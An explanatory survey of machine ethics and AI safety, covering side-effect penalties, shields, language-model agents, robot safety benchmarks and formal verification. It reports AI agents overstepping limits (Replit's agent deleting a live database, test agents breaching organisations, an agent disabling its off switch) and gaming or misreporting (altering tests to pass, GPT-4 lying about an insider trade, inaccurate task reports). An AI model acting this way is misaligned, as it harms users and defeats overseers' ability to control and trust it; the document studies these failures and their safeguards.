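Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that "machine ethics" is a consistent idea. If the term covers any machine designed to have good effects, it applies to things that nobody would normally say have ethics. If it covers only real moral agents, it may not apply to any existing machine.

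Formosa and Ryan try to find a middle ground by calling a machine ethical only if it represents ethical considerations explicitly and acts on them. Their simplest example is a car that, when a crash is unavoidable, counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller group. A critic could reply that counting people is no more ethical than counting parcels, because the car doesn't understand why people matter and its designers chose the rule. This is a good reason to be careful with the word "ethical", but it doesn't affect the engineering question, because a car that takes the number of people into account will behave differently from one that doesn't.

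### Two cases where time runs out

Both sides accept that most machines only need to be safe. They disagree about whether there are jobs in which a machine can't be kept apart from people, can't stop safely, and can't wait for a human to decide. Ben Byford, one of the eight, mentions stock market programs as too fast for people to supervise. But a firm can set limits in advance and stop its program automatically, so these programs don't clearly meet all three conditions.

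A driverless car on an ordinary street comes closer. Suppose someone steps out 10 metres in front of a car travelling at 30 mph, or 13.4 metres a second. The car will reach the person in about three-quarters of a second, too soon for anyone to take over, and separation would mean keeping pedestrians off the street. But the car can still brake. If it slows by 7 metres per second every second, and the brakes reach full force at once, it will hit the person at

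√(13.4² − 2 × 7 × 10) ≈ 6.3 metres a second

or about 14 mph. The person would probably survive.

Formosa and Ryan argue that cars will sometimes have to choose whom to hit. Müller doubts that a car will ever face a real trolley problem, because the thought experiment assumes a few fixed options and perfect knowledge of their outcomes. A car has to estimate where people are and how they will move, and a mistake could make it swerve into someone who was never in danger. A rule to brake hard, and to swerve only into clear space, would cover nearly every emergency. It might occasionally lead to more deaths than a perfectly informed choice. But lawmakers could debate the rule in advance, and the car would not have to compare the value of people's lives.

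Scheutz's care robot, which can't reach its supervisor when its patient needs pain relief, is a harder case. The robot can't do its job at a distance, and doing nothing leaves the patient in pain. Its designers could still prevent most such emergencies with a backup phone line. A doctor could also authorise a dose in advance, and a locked dispenser could prevent the robot from giving more.

The difficulty comes when the instructions don't cover a situation. The patient might seem confused, or be unable to remember whether she has already taken a tablet from the bedside table. The robot then has to weigh her pain against the risk of an overdose, and both giving the medicine and withholding it could harm her. This is a good reason to give the robot functional morality, though it may choose badly if it can't reliably recognise confusion. The dispenser would stop the robot from giving her more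 than the doctor allowed, but it couldn't account for any tablet she had taken from the bedside table.

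## Can a learning agent avoid damage nobody told it to avoid?

A care robot has no instructions for events its designers didn't expect. An agent that learns from reward can lack guidance in far more situations, because its reward may cover only the task, as with the robot vacuum cleaner that knocked over a vase.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) set out this problem early, and later researchers build on it. Its example is a fictional robot that cleans an office. If the robot's reward depends on only one aspect of the office, damage to anything else doesn't reduce that reward, so the robot may do a lot of damage for a tiny gain in speed. Real robots cause unintended damage too. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) describes a vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing the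 mess around the house.

### Why a list is not enough

The designers could subtract points for breaking a vase, which would protect it. But the same robot could short out an electrical socket or damage a wall, and every new building contains things the designers have never seen. They would also have to set a penalty for each kind of damage in proportion to the others and to the reward for a clean floor. In practice, designers tend to add penalties after they see something go wrong, so the penalties don't prevent the first accident.

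*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) starts from the premise that designers' goals are too complex to write down exactly, so the agent always works from an approximation. But Amodei and colleagues saw some hope for a general remedy, because knocking over furniture is bad whether a robot is cleaning or painting. People have also usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a random change is more likely to be harmful than helpful.

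Researchers have tried four main methods. Constrained learning and shielding still need someone to specify the damage, while impact penalties and inference from the reward are meant to work without that.

### Capping the cost

In constrained learning, designers keep damage separate from reward. They attach a cost to each kind of damage, and the agent looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward while keeping the expected cost under a cap:

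maximise E[r₁ + r₂ + …] subject to E[c₁ + c₂ + …] ≤ d

Here r and c are the reward and cost at each step, E means the average over many runs, and d is the cap. One common training method multiplies the cost by a weight and subtracts the result from the reward. The program raises the weight while the average cost is above the cap and lowers it while the average cost is below. A hotel manager can therefore set the cap at one breakage per 1,000 cleanings without working out how many patches of dirt a vase is worth.

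Because the cap applies to an average, the agent may cause as much damage as the cap allows. Suppose a short route earns 10 and breaks a vase, a long route earns 9 and breaks nothing, and the cap is 0.1 vases per trip. The best behaviour under the cap is to take the short route on one trip in ten, which earns 9.1 on average. A cap of zero would prevent this, but strict limits can rule out the task itself. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a robot that must never do anything irreversible and so could not make an omelette, because it would have to break eggs.

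The main problem with penalising specific kinds of damage is that a penalty for breaking vases does not protect the socket. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) argue in *Conservative Agency* that designers may not be able to specify every constraint that matters.

### Blocking forbidden actions

A shield is a checker that blocks any action that could break a stated rule. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues generate the shield from a rule written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the robot never touches the vase". The shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions before each decision, or check the agent's choice afterwards and correct that choice only if it would break the rule.

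A useful shield has to look ahead. If a fast robot needs two squares to stop, a shield that blocks only the last step before the vase acts too late. Engineers can avoid this by working backwards through a model of the robot and its surroundings. They mark every state in which the robot has broken the rule, then every state from which it can't be sure of avoiding a marked one, and repeat the second step until there are no more to mark. The shield then blocks any action that might lead to a marked state. Unlike a cap on average damage, the shield can work from the start of training, when the agent is still trying things at random.

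Like the safety controller on a factory arm, a shield enforces only the rules someone has given it. It also depends on an accurate model. If the floor is more slippery than it is in the model, the robot may still slide into the vase. Shields are better at enforcing prohibitions than duties. In Dargasz's bridge world, for example, the agent had to learn to carry out rescues.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) examines another weakness, which it calls norm avoidance. Suppose a robot must stay out of the kitchen unless the smoke alarm is ringing, and the quickest way to its goal is through the kitchen. The robot could learn to set off the alarm and then go through without breaking the rule. The paper proposes recording whether the agent or an outside cause made the rule stop applying and, if it was the agent, counting this against it for the rest of the run. That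 should help with exceptions written into a rule, but not with damage that no rule mentions.

### Charging for impact

An impact penalty covers damage in general. Krakovna and colleagues write the agent's total reward as

task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

where the baseline is a state of the world used for comparison, d measures how far the current state differs from it, and β is a weight. An agent can then still break eggs for an omelette, because the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty, but breaking a vase to save a few seconds isn't worthwhile.

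A simple way to measure the difference is to check whether the agent could still restore the baseline. This fails as soon as something irreversible happens, because the penalty is already at its maximum, and the agent receives the same penalty for breaking a hundred vases as for breaking one.

Relative reachability counts how many possible states the agent has put out of reach:

d = (1 ÷ N) × Σ max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0)

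N is the number of possible states, and the sum covers all of them. R(x, s) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how easily the agent can get from state x to state s. In a simplified example, a room contains only two vases, and R is 1 for any state the agent can reach at all. Each vase can be whole or broken, which gives four states, and an agent that has broken neither can still reach all four. After it breaks one, it can reach only two, so the penalty is 0.5. After it breaks both, it can reach only one, so the penalty is 0.75. The penalty therefore grows with the amount of damage but is far from proportional to it. Breaking the second vase adds half as much as breaking the first, and in a larger room, breaking a tenth would add only about 0.001.

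Attainable utility preservation, developed by Turner and colleagues, replaces the possible states with a set of other goals. In the version that Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, use, the penalty for taking action a in state s is

λ × (1 ÷ n) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

where n is the number of other goals, λ is the weight, and Qᵢ is the total reward that the agent could still expect if it pursued goal i from then on. The agent earns nothing for these goals, which only measure how much an action changes what it could do. The reasoning is that damage to a factory's equipment interferes with making many different products, probably including those that the designers forgot to mention.

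The vertical bars mean that the penalty counts gains as well as losses. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage an agent from disabling its own off switch, because doing so improves its prospects on nearly every goal. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains may also lead the agent to avoid useful improvements.

### One penalty worked through

The same two routes can be scored with two other goals, arranging flowers in the vase and sweeping the hall. Breaking the vase lowers the agent's prospects for the flowers by 5 and leaves those for the hall unchanged, so the average change is (5 + 0) ÷ 2 = 2.5. With a weight of 1 on this change, the short route scores 10 − 2.5 = 7.5. If the long route changes neither prospect, it still scores 9, so the agent takes it without being told that vases are valuable.

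In practice, almost any movement affects something. Suppose the long route uses enough of the battery to lower both prospects by 1, while the short route uses too little to matter. The long route then has an average penalty of 1, and the weight determines which route the agent takes.

| Weight | Short route | Long route | Doing nothing | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 | 0 | Short route, breaks the vase |
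| 0.5 | 8.75 | 8.5 | 0 | Short route, breaks the vase |
| 1 | 7.5 | 8 | 0 | Long route |
| 5 | −2.5 | 4 | 0 | Long route |
| 10 | −15 | −1 | 0 | Nothing |

The agent breaks the vase at weights below about 0.67 and does nothing at weights above 9. Turner and colleagues suggested in 2019 that designers could start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does something useful. This works in the table, where an agent that does nothing at a weight of 10 takes the long route at 5.

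The method would fail if none of the other goals depended on the vase, because the short route would then have no penalty and would score higher at every weight. Adding goals can also weaken the protection. If there are ten goals and only the flower goal depends on the vase, the average change is 0.5. At a weight of 1, the short route scores 9.5, more than the long route could score even without a penalty. Designers don't have to list every kind of damage, but the method's success still depends on which goals they choose, or on luck if they choose at random.

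### The choice of baseline

The obvious baseline is the state of the world when the agent started, but an agent using it may try to stop other people from changing things. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the agent with this baseline and a relative reachability penalty took the dish off the belt.

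The penalty can instead compare the present with what would have happened if the agent had never acted. This avoids the problem, since the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, but it can lead an agent to undo its own good work. In another test, a vase is about to fall off the end of a belt, and the agent earns a reward for removing it. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline, and the penalty continues for as long as the vase survives. With most versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

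A stepwise baseline compares the result of the agent's latest action only with what would have happened if it had done nothing at that step. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing keeps it safe, so the agent receives no further penalty. But this baseline can miss delayed harm. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is already falling by the next step and will break no matter what the agent does. Researchers therefore simulate the future with and without each action and penalise the agent for the difference immediately.

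Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, found a problem even with comparing each action to doing nothing from that point on. Suppose a robot has to open the front door to go to a shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The robot is penalised for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door behind it. The broken vase is then the default outcome, so closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues recommend going back to the comparison with never having acted, which gives the robot a reason to close the door.

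That is the same baseline that led an agent to put a vase back on the belt. In both cases the agent reverses an effect of its own earlier action. Almost anyone would want it to close the door but leave the vase off the belt. Whether the agent should reverse an effect depends on what the task was for, and neither baseline includes that information.

Doing nothing may also be dangerous. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, point out that an agent driving a car might find that the least disruptive action is to take its hands off the wheel. Switching off the motors would be a poor baseline for a two-legged robot, because it would fall. A better baseline for a car would be to keep following the road, but designers would then need a different baseline for every job. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a proposal by Kosoy to judge an agent's performance against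 that of an agent that hands every decision to a person. The same comparison might also suit an impact penalty where the agent can predict what a competent person would do.

### Treating the reward as evidence

The fourth method changes how the agent interprets its reward. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the stated reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and assume that the designer chose it because it worked well in the training environment. The agent considers several possible true rewards and updates its belief in each by Bayes' rule:

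P(true reward | stated reward) ∝ P(stated reward | true reward) × P(true reward)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term on the right is high if following the stated reward in training leads to behaviour that the true reward also favours.

Suppose the designer trained the agent in rooms without vases. Perhaps the designer doesn't care about vases, or perhaps breaking one is worth −100. Both possibilities fit the stated reward equally well, because they lead to the same behaviour in a room with no vase. An agent that began by thinking them equally likely still does, so it values the short route past a vase at

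0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (10 − 100) = −40

and takes the long route for 9. It would do so as long as it gave the second possibility more than a 1 per cent chance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more cautious kind of planning, which avoids routes whose value is very uncertain. They tested it in a simulated landscape where the designer had planned for grass and dirt but not for lava. Their agent avoided the lava even in a version where its designer had given it no category for lava, and they report that it did much better than agents that took the stated reward literally.

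This method fails if the designer's mistake was already present in training. Suppose the training room contained a vase and the designer forgot about it. The agent assumes the designer would have penalised breaking the vase if it mattered, so it takes the missing penalty as evidence that it doesn't. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that the agent also avoids new things that are beneficial. For example, a cleaning robot might refuse to cross a new carpet.

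### Results in simulated worlds

Most of the early tests took place in gridworlds, which are simulated rooms made of a few dozen squares. In one from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), the shortest route to the goal pushes a box into a corner, where it is permanently stuck. An ordinary learning agent takes that route. Turner and colleagues added four more tests in 2019, in which the agent had to avoid bumping into a person, leave its off switch alone, keep a rescued vase safe, and not interfere with a moving pallet. Their method passed all five tests when it could plan with a perfect model of the room. A version without the model disabled the off switch because it did not account for delayed effects. An early form of relative reachability failed the off-switch and vase tests.

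Surprisingly, five randomly generated goals were enough to protect the box in the box test, which supports the idea that damage tends to interfere with many goals at once. But reaching the assigned goal ended the run, which removed any chance of achieving the others, so the agent never finished its task when the weight exceeded 1.

Larger worlds are harder to handle because the exact calculations grow quickly. Relative reachability compares every pair of states, and a world with a million states has a trillion pairs. In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues tested a related method that rewards an agent for remaining able to do possible future tasks. In a puzzle with three boxes, an ordinary agent caused three side effects per run. The exact version of the method ran out of memory, but an agent using an approximation caused about one side effect per run.

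SafeLife was a much bigger test, based on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. In such a grid, one careless move can destroy a pattern some distance away. The agent earns points for creating or removing certain patterns, but green patterns don't affect its reward. To measure side effects, Wainwright and Eckersley compared the green cells at the end of a run with what they would have been without the agent. Ordinary agents performed well but did a lot of damage.

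Turner and colleagues then tested their penalty in SafeLife with a single other goal. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number. The other goal was to make that number high. The table compares the results with those of an agent trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects compared with ordinary agent | Reward compared with ordinary agent |
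|---|---|---|
| Create patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |
| Create patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create patterns while other cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

The last result is the most impressive, because a cruder penalty for any change from the starting state usually left the agent with no reward at all in that task. In the second and third tasks, where little changed unless the agent acted, agents trained with the cruder penalty did less damage but earned less reward. The main comparison tested agents on the same eight or so levels they had trained on. Side effects tended to increase when the researchers trained agents on more levels, although the researchers' own penalty still helped. When they raised the weight of that penalty far enough, the agent stopped moving.

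### Larger models and real rooms

By 2026 researchers were applying the same idea to language models. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the other goals with scores from several overseers, such as smaller models, and penalise an action if its scores differ from those of a cautious default. They also adjust the weight automatically. After each action,

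new weight = old weight + η × (loss − target)

where the loss is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it didn't, the target is the acceptable rate of harm, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With a target of 5 per cent and η = 0.1, a harmful action raises the weight by 0.095 and a safe one lowers it by 0.005, so one harmful action cancels out 19 safe ones. In tests on software repair and text-based games, the rate of violations closely matched the target. This largely solves the problem of choosing a weight, but only if somebody can detect each harm soon after it happens. It also controls a long-run average, like the cap in constrained learning, so it suits frequent small harms better than rare disasters.

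An agent that is unsure about a side effect could also ask the user, but training may not teach it to. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) trained small language models that operate software tools, using examples of both correct and unnecessary actions. Adding the examples of unnecessary actions brought no improvement over training on correct ones alone. When it was unclear which contact the user meant, no version of the model learned to ask.

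None of these tests used a physical robot. A SafeLife agent receives the exact contents of every square near it, but a household robot has to work out from its sensors what is in the room and what would happen if it bumped into something. The penalty can also depend on how the room is described. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a spinning fan, which can be described as a constant part of the room or as something that is always changing. A robot vacuum cleaner that doesn't recognise a vase can't predict that breaking it would make its other goals harder to achieve, so a soft bumper and a low top speed may protect the vase better than any of these penalties.

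## Do agents built on language models stay within their instructions?

A household robot run by a language model might not need a penalty to protect a vase, because the model has learned from human writing that people don't want their vases broken. A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools or a robot body. The model receives a request, written instructions and a list of tools, such as one that deletes a file. It produces a command, and another program runs the command and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next command. This continues until the model reports that the task is finished.

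Designers of an agent built on a language model no longer have to write down everything that matters to people, but the agent can still misread a request or exceed its permission. Suppose an office manager asks an agent to clear old files out of a shared folder. The agent might delete files that nobody has opened for a year, when the manager meant drafts that a later version had replaced. It might also go into a colleague's folder without permission and delete old files there too. If there is no backup, either error is permanent.

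### Knowing a rule and following it

A model that can state a rule may still break it, as GPT-4 did when it bought shares on an inside tip. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) gives a physical example of an agent that reasoned explicitly about the obstacles around it and then produced plans that ignored them.

Agents can break their instructions partly because an instruction only makes some outputs more likely than others, whereas a shield blocks a forbidden action whatever the learning program chooses. The instruction is part of the same text as the request, the files the agent has read and the results of its earlier commands. Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ethics by Configuration* that material the agent reads while it works can override its instructions.

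The way developers train and score models may also make them less likely to follow a rule. Cheong and colleagues cite a 2025 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that leading models had altered tests or scoring code to raise their scores. A coding agent that edits a failing test until it passes is doing something its goal didn't rule out, as the robot vacuum cleaner did when it broke the vase. Unlike the vacuum cleaner, a language model could probably explain, if asked, why its action was wrong.

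Sometimes it isn't obvious what staying within instructions requires. Cheong and colleagues imagine an agent that is allowed to work in only one directory and finds a password written into a file outside that directory. The agent could fix the file, report it or leave it alone. Reporting seems best, because a person can then remove the danger without the agent exceeding its permission.

Agents also make mistakes in ordinary office work, when nobody is trying to mislead them. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026), the two countries' AI safety institutes, each built a version of a test for whether agents leak data during routine tasks. None of the three agents tested was both correct and safe in every scenario. Some accessed data they didn't need, and their reports of what they had done were not always accurate.

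### Incidents outside the laboratory

In July 2025 a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a business's live database, although its user had told it to make no further changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and said it should never have been possible. The data were recoverable. Replit responded by separating the databases that developers use for testing from live ones, a safeguard that does not depend on the agent following instructions.

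A year later, agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR investigated and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored. Anthropic, another AI company, disclosed the same month that its models had breached three real organisations during tests that people had set up wrongly. In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

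The agents in the hacking tests were supposed to attack something, so the tests are weak evidence of how often an office agent would break into another company. They are better evidence that a boundary can fail when it exists only in the instructions or in an incorrectly configured test. The database case is closer to everyday use, but it doesn't provide a failure rate either, because nobody knows how many similar agents did their work without trouble that month.

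### Do robots refuse dangerous commands?

An agent that controls a robot can injure people directly, so researchers test whether it refuses harmful requests. In SafeAgentBench, a 2024 test, they gave nine agents hazardous household tasks in a simulated home. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite*, the most cautious agent using GPT-4 rejected only 10 per cent of the hazardous tasks that were described in detail. Another agent, ProgPrompt, rejected 7 per cent and caused the hazardous result in 51 per cent. It apparently tried and failed in the other 42 per cent or so, which means that its lack of skill prevented far more harm than its caution did, and that a more capable agent that refused as rarely would be more dangerous.

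GPT-6 Astra, a much newer model than GPT-4, has also done badly. In a 2026 experiment that *When the World Is the Test Suite* attributes to Sun and Zhang, the model controlled a real robot arm while under deliberate attack and produced the harmful outcome in all five tasks, with only one trial per task. The result shows that such attacks can work but not exactly how reliably, because attacks with a true success rate of 80 per cent would still succeed five times out of five about a third of the time.

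Some commands are abusive without being physically dangerous to carry out. When researchers asked four chatbots from late 2023 to rate tasks for a robot, the chatbots accepted some seriously harmful ones, including taking away a person's mobility aid. A robot could do this without exceeding any limit on force.

### The ASIMOV benchmark

Google DeepMind has developed the ASIMOV benchmark to test what it calls semantic safety, meaning whether a robot's action makes sense given what is going on around it. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the first version, which described a scene and an instruction and asked a model whether the instruction was desirable. The researchers tested models with and without a "constitution", a written set of rules such as Asimov's three laws.

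*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder version with three parts. The first has 319 written scenarios based on injury reports from American hospitals. In one, a three-year-old has one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. The model has to choose the most likely injury, judge how severe it would be, and predict what would happen if the robot alerted the grandmother. The second part has 287 short videos of accidents, and the model has to find the last moment when a robot could have prevented the injury.

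The third part has 164 pictures, each with a stated physical limit. For example, a robot may lift up to 10 kg with one arm, must use both arms for objects between 10 and 20 kg, and may not lift anything heavier. The model points to the objects it can safely pick up. The table gives results from September 2025.

| What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Identify the most likely injury from a written scene | 92.3% correct, averaged over three leading models |
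| Judge whether the injury would be severe | 88.7% correct, averaged over the same models |
| Judge how an action would change the risk | About 74% correct for the top models |
| Judge how severe an injury would be after the action | About 66% correct for the top models |
| Keep to a stated limit when pointing at objects | Broke the limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases, depending on the model |

The models did best at describing danger in words and worst at choosing objects within a physical limit. They also recognised fewer risks in video than in text: GPT-5's accuracy fell by 40 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.1's by 27. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of the last safe moment was wrong by 0.75 seconds on average. A person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 1.2 metres in that time, which is more than the separation distance calculated earlier for a factory arm.

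Pointing at one forbidden object counts as a violation even if every other choice is correct, which makes the models look worse. But a model that pointed at nothing would get a perfect score on violations. Google DeepMind also used its own models to generate the scenes and then tested one of those models, which could favour Gemini.

Jindal and colleagues found that models broke fewer limits when they had more time to reason before answering. A model given extra training on worked examples of this reasoning outperformed all the leading ones. This suggests that part of the gap between knowing a limit and applying it can be closed, at least on tests that resemble the training.

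### Noticing a hazard in an ordinary request

Refusing is not always the right response. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) distinguishes tests that use openly hazardous commands from those in which the request is harmless but the surroundings are dangerous. IS-Bench, a test of the second type, has 161 simulated scenarios containing 388 risks. In an example from *EMBGuard* (2026), someone asks a robot to clean a kitchen sink that has an electric blender in it. Refusing would be safe but useless. The robot should move the blender out and then clean the sink, and the test checks whether it does these in the right order.

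If a robot has to wipe a sink with a blender in it, a filter that blocks dangerous actions isn't enough, because it would stop the wiping but wouldn't remove the blender. The robot has to notice the hazard itself. Simulated tests of such tasks are more realistic than written questions because, as *From bits to atoms* (2026) explains, a single action can immediately change what is dangerous. But a simulator can restore the room after every attempt, so it doesn't show whether a real robot could recover from a mistake.

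In July 2026 Google DeepMind introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which covers more of what an agent does. The company's *Evals* lists four abilities: refusing tasks that break operating limits, stopping the robot when hardware fails or a person is too close, not attempting tasks the robot is unlikely to complete, and asking for help when an instruction is unclear. The last two matter because a robot can cause harm by attempting a well-meant task it can't do.

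The company released the benchmark with Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that plans a robot's task and passes each step to a second model that moves the motors. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that in the developer's own tests the model did better than its predecessor and other leading models at following safety limits and detecting people nearby. It also stopped a humanoid robot when someone came close and resumed work once the area was clear. In *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), which sets out the model's permitted uses, Google DeepMind tells customers not to use it where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or damage to property. Taken literally, that would rule out many household jobs, including carrying a pan of hot soup.

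Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Each layer has holes, but a hazard has to pass through all of them to cause harm. This protection works only if the holes are in different places. A language model that fails to recognise a person may both plan an unsafe movement and fail to order a stop. A factory scanner doesn't have to recognise anything, so it would probably still detect that something was there.

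### Controls for each kind of error

Engineers can limit what an agent does without making the model more likely to follow instructions. The table shows how the main controls would apply to the agent that clears out the shared folder.

| Control | In the office example | What it limits | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal permissions | The agent can open only the shared folder | Acting outside its permission | It deletes the wrong files inside the folder |
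| Separate account | The agent has its own login instead of the manager's | Using powers that belong to a person | Someone gives the account too much access |
| Reversible actions | Deleted files stay in a bin for 30 days | Permanent damage | Nobody notices the loss within 30 days |
| Confirmation | The manager approves the list before the bin is emptied | Misreadings that would become permanent | The manager approves without reading |
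| Spending cap | The agent can spend at most $20 a day on paid services | The cost of any error | Small losses continue every day |
| Written instructions | "Old" means that a later version exists | Misreading the request | The agent doesn't follow them |

Giving the agent a separate account with minimal permissions and no access to the live database would have protected that database in 2025. These limits are harder to apply when the job requires powerful access. An agent that publishes software must be able to change the live system at some point, though its owner can grant that access for only a few minutes.

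Making actions reversible is the most broadly useful of these measures, because it helps regardless of what caused the error. Engineers can often do this with little effort, for instance by holding outgoing emails for ten minutes. Some effects can't be reversed, such as a stranger copying private data or a robot cutting a cable. Payments may also be final, as Lobstar Wilde's transfer was, but a spending cap can limit the loss.

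The agent can learn what the manager meant by "old" only from written instructions. A permission system can restrict access to a folder, but it has no setting that makes the agent interpret a vague word sensibly.

### What developers write in instruction files

Many software projects keep files that tell coding agents how to behave. Gao and colleagues collected 40,079 of these files from 8,893 public projects in 2026. They used two language models, checked against human readers, to find statements that matched Australia's national principles for AI ethics. They found at least one in 39.4 per cent of files. This probably overstates how often developers were thinking about ethics, because an instruction counted if it matched a principle, even if its author only wanted good software.

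The most common subjects were accountability, in 20.6 per cent of files, and transparency, in 16 per cent. Privacy and security came next, followed by reliability and safety. Only 0.6 per cent dealt with the wellbeing of people, society or the environment. The researchers also read several hundred files closely, including 93 for fairness. None of the 93 mentioned discrimination or bias, and most dealt with practical matters such as translating menus or making a program work for people with disabilities.

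Agents' instructions are often specific. One requires the agent to stop and name any missing settings rather than work around them, and another forbids weakening a test to make it pass. Some were added after something went wrong. For example, one project blocks a command that had destroyed people's work several times.

That last rule was unusual because it was in a settings file, so software could enforce it. Settings, hooks (scripts that run automatically at set points and can block an action) and files that connect the agent to outside tools made up only 1.4 per cent of the files with ethical content. The true share of enforced rules may be higher, since a script can block a destructive command without containing any text about ethics. Even so, most of the rules that Gao and colleagues found were requests to the model, and the study did not test whether agents obey them. Cheong and colleagues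 also write that a written instruction records what a team intends but does not enforce it. They recommend turning instructions into automatic checks where possible and referring the rest to a person.

### Approving without reading

Developers rely heavily on human approval before an agent acts. Of the 95 files that Gao and colleagues studied for accountability, 57 required it, most often before the agent applied changes or did something irreversible or visible to outsiders. Only 15 called for a person to inspect the finished work.

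Approval protects people only if they read what they approve. The Citigroup trader dismissed a pop-up full of warnings without reading them all, and Uber's test driver stopped watching a car that nearly always drove itself. Gao and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who used AI coding assistants often wrote less secure code while believing it was more secure. This evidence suggests that people will check an agent's requests less carefully as the agent becomes more reliable, though none of it measures that checking directly.

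The number of approval requests matters too. Suppose an agent makes 200 a day and each takes 30 seconds to read properly. Reading them all would take 100 minutes, and someone who bought the agent to save time will probably start clicking "yes" without reading. If the agent asks only before the four actions that nobody could reverse, reading takes two minutes. Asking less often could make people safer, provided that the other 196 actions really are reversible and somebody reviews them later.

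Limiting agents' output can also help human reviewers keep up. For this reason, one project in the study lets each person's agents submit at most ten sets of changes a day. Cheong and colleagues also suggest a second reviewer for sensitive choices and a clear division between what an agent may do alone and what it may only propose. They have not tested this advice with working teams.

A careful reader can still approve the wrong thing if the request is inaccurate. An agent that has misread its task may describe a deletion as routine, and GPT-4 usually gave its manager a false reason for the insider trade. A confirmation screen should therefore show the exact command and a list of the files or payments it would affect, and ordinary software should produce both instead of the model. The office manager would then see that the agent was about to delete 3,000 files, even if the agent's summary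 mentioned only a few old drafts.

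## How can anyone show that a machine is safe enough?

Nobody can check every decision of a driverless car in advance, so its maker has to persuade regulators and the public that the car will do little enough harm. The maker can offer three main kinds of evidence. A mathematical proof can cover every possible case, but only within a model of the world. Testing can show that a failure is rare, at least in conditions like those of the test. A record of real use shows how much harm the machine has done, but only after people have been exposed to the machine.

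### Proving that a program keeps its priorities

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program has a stated property. One common method is model checking, in which software searches every state the program can reach for one that breaks the property. Suppose a lift serves ten floors, its doors are open or closed, and it is moving or still. That makes 10 × 2 × 2 = 40 states, and a model checker can confirm that the lift never reaches one in which it moves with the doors open.

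In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), Dennis, Fisher and Winfield applied this method to Winfield's consequence engine, which simulates a robot's possible actions and permits those that do people the least harm. Model checking of this kind needs a finite number of states, so they rebuilt the rescue experiment as a grid of 25 squares with a hole in the middle. At each step, the robot could move to any square, and each of two simulated people had a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole.

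The checker proved that the robot always reached its destination. It could not prove that nobody fell into the hole, because the robot travelled in straight lines and the hole sometimes lay between it and the person in danger. A second program calculated that one person never fell in and the other had about a 72 per cent chance of doing so. Dennis and colleagues could prove the narrower claim that, if the robot believed that a person was in danger and that it had a safe path to that person, it would never come to believe that the person had fallen in.

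They then removed the grid and tested the engine alone, with four unnamed actions. Each action could lead to any combination of four outcomes, which were the person falling into the hole, the person colliding with something, and the same two for the robot. This gives 16 possible predictions for each action, and 16⁴ = 65,536 for all four together. The checker covered every combination and proved that the engine selected an action that it predicted would put the person in the hole only if it predicted the same for every other action. It also proved that the engine let the robot fall in only if it predicted that every alternative would put the robot or the person in the hole, or make the person collide with something.

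These proofs show that the engine applies its priorities correctly to its predictions, but not that the predictions are right. If the simulator places the hole half a metre from its real position, the engine may send someone into it without contradicting the proof. Similarly, a proof about Uber's braking rules would not have helped Elaine Herzberg, because the car's predictions of her path were wrong. The engine also simulates only one action at a time, so it could move the robot into a position where every later choice is harmful.

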